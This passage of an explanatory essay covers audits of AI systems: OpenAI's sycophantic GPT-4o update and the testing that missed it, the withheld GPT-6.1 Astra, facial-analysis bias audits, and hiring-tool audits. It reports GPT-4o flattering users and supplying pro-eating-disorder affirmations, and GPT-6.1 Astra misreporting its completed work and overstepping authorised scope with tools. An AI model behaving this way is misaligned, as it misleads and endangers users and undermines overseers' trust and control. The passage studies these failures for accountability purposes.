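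One image-captioning team in the study tried to think of possible biases in advance and built a test set around them. The tests showed that the captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses, and the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". But the team learned from customer complaints that the system recognised celebrities from some countries and routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer explained that fixing this was harder than adding pictures, because nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like. Shen and colleagues cite the same study as the source for the case of the captioner that labelled mosques and synagogues as churches after months of internal work on bias.

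The interviews probably overstate how often this happens. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, so many interviewees came from teams that had already been surprised by a problem. The survey reached a wider group, but it spread through contacts and social media, so its sample wasn't random. Still, respondents were probably more interested in fairness than their colleagues, and even their teams missed problems.

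For a planned test to stop a fault, somebody has to foresee the fault, the test has to detect it, and managers have to act on the result:

P(stopped) = P(foreseen) × P(detected, if foreseen) × P(acted on, if detected)

If each of these three is 80%, the company stops only about half of its faults (0.8³ = 0.51). Staff who simply try out the product can also find faults that nobody foresaw. The captioning team failed at the first step with foreign celebrities. OpenAI's staff had foreseen the fault, and some testers partly noticed it.

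### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

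OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much weight on short-term user feedback. The second followed on 2 May and described the tests that the company normally runs on an update:

- Offline evaluations: staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
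- Expert testing: experienced staff talk to the model to judge how it behaves. They call these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations: most of these look for direct harm by a malicious user, and some cover sensitive subjects such as suicide.
- A/B tests: a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

For models that may be especially capable or risky, OpenAI also checks for dangers such as the model helping with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards.

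The April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had also stated in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic.

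OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company watched usage and feedback for the next two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In both accounts, the company credits users with helping to reveal the problem, and in the first it thanks everyone who spoke up. It does not identify the complaints that mattered most, explain how they reached the people in charge, or show whether it would have noticed the problem anyway.

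### Why users' approval didn't reveal flattery

OpenAI trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company suspects that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

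Suppose there are only two signals, and w is the weight on user feedback:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user feedback

In a simplified example, a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the weight on user feedback, w, is 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 overall and the flattering one 0.62, so training favours candour. At 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so training favours flattery. The change happens at about 0.43. If three changes each add 0.15 to an effective weight that starts at zero, each looks harmless when tested separately, but together they raise the weight to 0.45, which is enough to favour flattery. The real system had more signals, and neither account gives their weights.

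OpenAI tested the combined model, but its A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also trained the model to increase. The test therefore partly measured whether that training had worked. Adding users wouldn't have solved this, because a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in a model that people liked for a bad reason.

Users may have approved of the update in testing and complained after its release for several reasons. Someone rating a single answer may enjoy praise that becomes irritating or worrying after a week. OpenAI similarly said in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An average can also hide the objections of a minority. If 99% of users mildly prefer the new version and 1% find it alarming, the average looks excellent, but 1% of 500 million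 is five million people. After the release, those people could show each other their conversations. The A/B test recorded ratings and usage, which gave them little opportunity to explain what was wrong.

### Untested or outweighed?

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, and the testers' unease was too vague to count as finding it. Their unease was still a warning, though, and the company also failed by letting other evidence outweigh it.

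The A/B results were poor evidence against the testers' warning, but the company treated users' approval as a reason to discount it. Suppose the testers' unease meant a 20% chance that the model had a serious personality fault. If a flattering model would do well in the A/B test 90% of the time and a sound update would do well 80% of the time, a good result would raise the chance of a fault slightly, to 22%.

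It also wouldn't have been sensible to ignore the scores every time a tester felt uneasy. Expert testers presumably often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped for every complaint would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for just a few days to investigate the testers' concerns. It could have put the same questions to the old and new versions, including some from users with bad plans or false beliefs, and counted how often each model agreed with the user.

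A SMACTR audit would probably have shown that no pre-release evaluation covered sycophancy, because the Model Spec had a written rule on it that an audit checklist could include. But SMACTR leaves the release decision to management, and OpenAI's managers might have seen the same A/B results and still released the update. The company might also not have ordered a full audit, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

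Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

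### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas.

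The first was deception, as GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", as the model would continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults matter more in a model that carries out long tasks by itself, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models. Unlike a flattering answer, which the user can at least read, a false report of completed work may be hard for the user to detect.

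This time OpenAI had measured the relevant behaviour, and the results were bad enough to outweigh the model's greater abilities. The decision fits the company's May 2025 promise to treat problems including deception as grounds for blocking a launch, but OpenAI also faced other pressures not to release the model. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems across the industry going rogue, so releasing a model with known faults of this kind would have been riskier for OpenAI than a year earlier.

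Comparison with the previous model is a limited standard. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If GPT-6 Astra was the predecessor Jain meant, GPT-6.1 Astra could have lost some of that improvement and still have been safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it could have been worse than both. Jain's judgement that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't reliable enough to release safely implies a minimum standard as well as a comparison.

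The number of tests matters too, as it did for Twitter's cropper. OpenAI may well have had strong evidence, but the statement that the model "regressed" doesn't include the size of the gap or the number of tasks it was based on.

The decision kept the model from customers but left some risk, because OpenAI's own staff still had to run the model to test it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as after release.

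### What outsiders could check

Anyone with access to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o could ask for its opinion on a terrible business plan and save the answer. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the model flattered people, and they could see that OpenAI had replaced it. But they had only a few days to test it further. After OpenAI restored the earlier version, nobody outside the company could put new questions to the withdrawn update or measure how often it had been sycophantic.

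Outsiders couldn't check the A/B results, the training signals or the testers' comments. The public knows about the testers' unease only because OpenAI chose to mention it in its second account, after leaving it out of the first. Willison (2025), an outside software developer, called the first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. Without the second account, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything wrong. The new details make the company look worse, which is some reason to believe them, but OpenAI still decided which details to publish.

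Outsiders couldn't test GPT-6.1 Astra. They could confirm that OpenAI hadn't released it in October as planned, but confirming the reason would require the model, or at least the test questions and results. Outsiders could repeat Twitter's cropping audit because Twitter published the code and data sources, and an outside evaluator with access to GPT-6.1 Astra might do something similar. Without such an evaluator, the public has to judge whether OpenAI had a motive to mislead. The safety explanation is plausible, because cancelling a model shortly before launch is expensive and admitting that the model deceived people is embarrassing. But a company can also gain a reputation for caution, and outsiders can't rule out that cost or some other problem contributed to the decision.

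Users can show that a company was wrong to release a model, but a decision to withhold one is much harder to prove wrong because the evidence stays inside the company.

This also makes it hard to judge how well internal review works in general. Suppose one company develops ten faulty versions in a year, releases one, and stops the other nine without announcing them. Another company releases all ten of its faulty versions, but users notice the fault in only one. The public would see one failure from each company. To tell the two companies apart, an auditor would need a record of every version that reached internal review, including the ones that were stopped.

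## Facial analysis: audits from outside without the company's consent

Anyone who can use a product on sale can test it, with or without the seller's consent, but outsiders can't test a model that a company never releases. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It was a third-party audit with only black-box access. The auditors chose the question, built the test and published the companies' names.

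### From one user's experience to a designed test

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini worked on an art installation in which people moved their heads to control coloured patterns on a wall. The commercial software that tracked their faces didn't work reliably for people with darker skin, so a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate it. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and those that did consistently got her gender wrong. In written testimony to the US Congress (*Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, 2019), Buolamwini recalled software that detected her face only after she put on a white mask.

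Her experience was evidence that the problem existed, but to compare groups she needed photographs of many people, and the usual test sets included too few people with darker skin. One US government benchmark of 500 people included only about 22 darker-skinned women (4.4%).

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high proportion of women, in countries where most people have either fairly dark or fairly light skin.

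They labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. Three annotators placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

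### What overall accuracy hid

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. All three sold gender classification to software developers, who could build it into their own products. The error rates were:

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
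| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was almost 94% accurate overall, but about 56 of its roughly 80 mistakes were on the 271 darker-skinned women, and none were on the 385 lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the three products were wrong about 47% of the time, which is hardly better than random guessing.

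The overall error rate is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the benchmark times its error rate. It therefore depends on who is in the benchmark. The US government set was 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same Microsoft error rates would give

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0% = 2.2%

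IBM's overall error would fall from 12.1% to 5.1%, though neither product would have improved for anyone.

The paper also seems to have swapped the names of two measures. Its definition would make the error rate for women the share of faces classified as female that actually belonged to men. But the published figures fit together only if the rate is the share of women whom the software misclassified. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

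Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and showed people of both skin groups. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as about 11%, but that is still less than half the rate for darker-skinned women.

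This is strong evidence of a disparity in results on official portraits, but the cause is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that are more common among people with darker skin. They couldn't check because the companies hadn't described their training data.

### Did naming the companies make them improve?

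In December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper without their names. They published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and the much smaller Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
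|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, which now did better than those of the two newcomers. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so it evidently got their attention, but this does not establish that naming the companies caused the improvement.

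However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have fallen from, say, 50% to 31% in the meantime, or it might not have changed. A difference-in-differences comparison like the one proposed for Yelp is impossible without a 2017 measurement.

The comparison also covered only five companies. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would take the top three places by chance one time in ten. Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the other two at random either. They added Amazon because police used its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too.

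IBM's account of the timing also weakens the case. Ruchir Puri, an IBM chief architect, told MIT Media Lab in early 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, IBM started months before the auditors contacted it, though it later tested the model against the questions she had raised.

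The fact that darker-skinned women gained the most also proves little, because they started with the highest error rates. Microsoft's error rate fell by a little over 90% both for them and overall. IBM's fell by about half for darker-skinned women but by nearly two-thirds overall, which one would not expect from an update aimed mainly at them.

The audit probably made the companies prioritize the problem more, and it certainly gave them a reason to measure it. No one knows how much of the improvement it caused. A proper experiment would test products from perhaps 20 companies, publicly name a random half of the companies, and then retest all the products. But the auditors would have to withhold known faults in the other ten companies' products, which would be hard to justify to the people those products misclassified.

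### Amazon's objections

The auditors named Amazon in their January 2019 re-audit, which tested its Rekognition product, and Amazon immediately disputed the results. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, set out the objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's first objection was that they had tested the wrong task. Facial analysis estimates characteristics such as gender or whether someone is smiling, while facial recognition checks whether two pictures show the same person. Police use recognition to look for suspects, and in Rekognition the two features use different technology and training data. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, likewise accused journalists of confusing the two in its *Note to Press* (2019).

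The objection is right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't mean that 31% of police searches will pick out the wrong woman. But Amazon sold gender classification too, and the audit measured that directly. Buolamwini replied that companies should check for harmful bias in every system that analyses faces, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Other researchers defended the audit in an open letter. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* lists Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, among the signatories.

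Amazon also objected that the paper didn't state the confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and customers can ignore answers that score too low. IBM's rerun of the audit shows how much the threshold can matter. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors accepted whichever gender scored higher.

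Suppose a program classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong. Its confidence score is at least 99% for 58 of them, and two of those 58 classifications are wrong. If the company sets 99% as its threshold, it can report an error rate of 3.4% (2/58) instead of 17%, but this leaves out 42 women. A fair report would state how many people in each group the threshold excludes. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would have excluded more of them.

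Customers also may not use the recommended threshold. Amazon advised police to accept only recognition results with at least 99% confidence. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo, in remarks quoted by Biometric Update, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". This was only one customer, and outsiders had no list of the others. Wood wrote that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition, but an office that ignored the advice would have had little reason to report itself.

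The third objection was that the audit had tested an outdated version. Amazon had made major improvements in November 2018, after the August test but before publication. It had then tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between the groups.

Amazon's test was large enough that an error rate near 31% would have been obvious. The update may well have fixed much of the problem. But AWS didn't give the error rates, the threshold or the source of the photographs, and it compared ethnic groups rather than skin types. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test, and they couldn't go back to the August version to find out whether the update or the choice of photographs explained the different results.

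Auditors can reduce this problem by saving every raw answer and rerunning the test just before they publish, but they can't stop a company from changing the product the next day.

### Passing the test without wider improvement

When a test is public, companies know exactly what outsiders will measure. The auditors hadn't given anyone the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark before the re-audit, but their paper described it well enough for a company to collect the same portraits. A developer could then add similar portraits to the training data until the error rate on the benchmark fell. The product might still fail on dim snapshots, or on people from parts of the world that the six parliaments don't represent.

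In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used a different set of faces, with 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of skin group and gender. In October 2019, the gap between the best and worst groups in accuracy in classifying gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. Each group had 400 photographs, so these gaps amount to one and two photographs. Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

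Microsoft's gender classifier therefore also had low error rates on people who weren't members of parliament. But the same two companies had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the task an audit publicised.

The comparison doesn't establish that, though it is plausible. Guessing age is harder for everyone, and Amazon's estimate was within eight years only 58% of the time. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits. Clarifai, which had no audit to respond to, had a smaller age gap of about 11 points, although it was slightly less accurate overall than Amazon. The results do show that a company can nearly eliminate a disparity in one task while a large one remains in another.

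Raji and colleagues also question whether gender classification was worth improving. Sorting everyone into two categories excludes non-binary people no matter how accurate the software is, and an audit that uses equal accuracy as its standard can make gender classification itself seem acceptable.

### What official tests show now

The error rates from 2017 and 2018 are out of date because the companies have replaced the versions that the auditors tested. IBM left the facial-recognition market in June 2020. The most extensive current results come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they mostly concern recognition, the task that Amazon had said mattered for police work.

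Companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs it keeps secret so that developers can't tune their software to the test set. Unlike *Gender Shades*, this method needs the companies' cooperation. Wood said in 2019 that Rekognition was too large to download and test outside Amazon's cloud.

In a 2019 study, NIST found that the rate of false positives, in which software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. The rate of false negatives, in which software fails to match two pictures of the same person, often varied by less than a factor of three. The algorithms differed greatly, and in searches of a database, the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Amazon was right that recognition needed a separate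 test, but many recognition algorithms also had large disparities.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June (Grother, 2026), describes broad and lasting gains, with leading algorithms finding one person among 12 million even when the face is in shadow or the head is turned. False match rates still differ between groups. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, the chance of wrongly matching two men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana.

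Even with excellent photographs, face recognition algorithms can produce more false matches in some demographic groups than in others, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. If a group was rare in the training data, an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people within it. A threshold that works well for another group then lets through more false matches in this one.

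The difference matters more in a search. If software compares a man's photograph with those of 10,000 other men from his country, the rates above would produce about 0.4 false matches for a Polish man and 6.5 for a Ghanaian man. Some search products don't compare pairs of photographs in this way, so NIST has to test them separately.

Even a good official test doesn't cover what customers do with the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Like the complaints about Yelp, these cases can't be converted to a rate. In one case, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without other evidence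 to support the match.

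## Hiring tools: audits paid for by the audited company

Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis without permission, but hiring software is harder to test from outside. An applicant sees at most one result, and only the employer and the vendor know everyone else's results. Auditors therefore usually need the vendor's cooperation. The vendor or the employer often pays them, which makes the audit a commissioned one even where a law calls the auditor independent.

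Few companies wanted algorithm audits at first. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, estimated that there were about 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms. Auditors told The Markup that companies feared an audit might cause legal trouble.

One exception was pymetrics, a start-up whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The games are based on psychological experiments and are supposed to reveal traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers in that role play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a wider group. The model then recommends applicants who play like the best workers.

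In 2020 pymetrics let a team from Northeastern University inspect its source code. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" and think it may be the first published fairness audit that a private company agreed to.

### What the auditors agreed to check

The audit concerned one promise. pymetrics said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under this rule, a test needs scrutiny if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. The contract, signed in March 2020, limited the auditors to five questions:

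- Does the code apply the rule correctly, for all seven race and gender categories that federal regulators use?
- Do the models use race or gender as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupt or slanted data?
- Could a careless or malicious pymetrics employee release a biased model?
- Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test?

Both sides took steps to protect the auditors' independence. pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, in full, before it saw any findings. The auditors didn't reveal which tests they planned to run. They had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it in public, but they had the final say over what they published. Only the code, data and internal manuals were confidential. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has posted the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report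 and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

The auditors received eight code files from pymetrics. One was the blank template that its data scientists start from, and the other seven came from completed jobs for clients. The company had picked five of those at random and included a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. Only the seventh came with its data, so the auditors spent most of their time on it.

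### What they found

The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models didn't use race or gender as inputs. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on the client's workers, but the software either corrected the bias or stopped.

On the fourth question, the auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading a model. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable, since a deliberate breach would require two people to collude.

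For the fifth question, the auditors examined how the software handles applicants who skip part of a game. It fills the gap with the median value for all players, which could distort the test because some groups had more gaps than others and played differently. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and reran the test. The model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, where an employer accepts only the top fifth of applicants.

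Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They didn't check pymetrics' annual retests of models already in use. They also didn't ask whether the games measure anything that matters at work, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

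### Whether the games predict job performance

The last exclusion drew the most fundamental criticism. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) argues that audits of hiring tools usually test for bias within limits the developer has set, and do not test the tool's basic assumption. For pymetrics, that assumption is that gameplay predicts job success. If it is false, it matters little whether the software works as intended.

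A fairness test alone can't distinguish a good hiring tool from one that tosses a coin for each applicant. The coin-tossing tool would recommend about half of every group, so it would easily meet the four-fifths rule, and it would use no data on race or gender. But it would be useless to the employer and arbitrary for applicants.

US law gives vendors little reason to fill this gap. The federal guidelines generally call for evidence that a test predicts job performance only after the test is shown to disadvantage a group. pymetrics did show the auditors a confidential presentation on studies of its games, and the auditors urged it to publish the results.

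A related omission is stability. A tool that measures lasting traits should give similar scores when someone plays the games in March and again in April. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) points out that audits of hiring tools concentrate on differences between groups and have paid little attention to stability.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) objects to the cooperative format itself because it let pymetrics help frame the questions. The auditors defend the format by arguing that an audit needs a clear standard, and that pymetrics had chosen one proposed by regulators. Both points seem right, since the auditors had real freedom in how they ran the tests, but pymetrics had decided which of its promises they would test. Four of the published paper's eight authors also worked for pymetrics, although the paper states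 that these four didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results.

### What 4 million real applications showed

Six years after the audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided fuller evidence from nearly 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The pooled results looked acceptable. The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90.

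The results changed when the researchers examined each job separately, which is how the federal guidelines are meant to be applied. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) fell short of the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions drew about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the shortfall appeared in 5.3% of positions, which drew about 15% of their applications.

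Pooling can hide such gaps because one job may offset another:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

A Black applicant for job A gains nothing from the results for job B.

The combined groups that the 2020 audit left out, such as Black women, also mattered. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that fell short for Black women.

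The auditors may have read the code correctly despite these results. The test they examined takes place before release and uses a reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each demographic group. People who later apply for a particular job may play differently, and the auditors had warned that they couldn't confirm whether the reference group resembled real applicants. They took some comfort from pymetrics' statement that it retested models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit didn't cover those retests. The 2026 data show that passing the first test didn't prevent unequal results in use, but not whether the retests worked, because the data include applications scored before a failing model could have been replaced.

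The 2026 study is also limited because only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Its significance test checks whether two groups' rates differ at all, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so some of the 82 positions may have true ratios slightly above 0.8. Like the auditors, the researchers had no data on whether the recommended applicants did the job well.

pymetrics had given the researchers its data under a contract that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block publication. A contract with the audited company therefore doesn't rule out an unwelcome result, if the researchers choose the question and see what happened to real people. The company now belongs to Harver, which didn't respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Bommasani and colleagues worry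 that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

### New York City's Local Law 144

pymetrics volunteered for its audit. Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, makes audits compulsory for some employers. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it.

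The law covers software only if it produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

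The auditor must be independent. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues explain in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that this excludes anyone who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since most of these authors work for BABL AI, which carries out audits under the law. Employers and vendors can choose their own auditors, as large platforms can under EU law.

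The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. Auditors have to report ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the pymetrics audit excluded. A ratio of 0.67 would fall short of the federal four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.67 and go on using the tool.

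### What the impact ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't include the number of people assessed. With 100 women and 100 men, a ratio of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.96. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap.

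The impact ratio also doesn't show how large the selection rates are. Selecting 2% of women and 3% of men gives a ratio of 0.67, as does selecting 60% and 90%, though the second gap affects far more applicants. Nor does the ratio compare rejection rates. If a tool passes 90% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio is close to parity at 0.91, yet the tool rejects the first group ten times as often.

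Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the city's rules have auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the very top scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is about 0.85 at the median but about 0.66 among the top 5% of scores. An audit could therefore publish a ratio of 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top 5%.

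An impact ratio, unlike the regression in the Apple Card investigation, does not adjust for differences between applicants. A low ratio might reflect a biased tool, a real difference in relevant skills among the people who applied, or a job advertisement that reached different kinds of candidates. An advantage is that nobody can make a gap disappear by choosing which characteristics to hold constant.

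The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, and an auditor may leave out any racial or sex category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Vendors may also combine records from several employers for a single audit. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example seems to pool all the data. In 2026, the city's guidance still didn't distinguish between ratios for each job and pooled ratios, the calculation that made pymetrics look acceptable.

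An impact ratio also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere, which can happen even when every employer's ratios are perfect. Pymetrics keeps applicants' game results for 330 days and reuses them when those applicants apply for other jobs. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% weren't recommended for any. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been roughly 3% (0.418^4).

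### Few employers posted an audit

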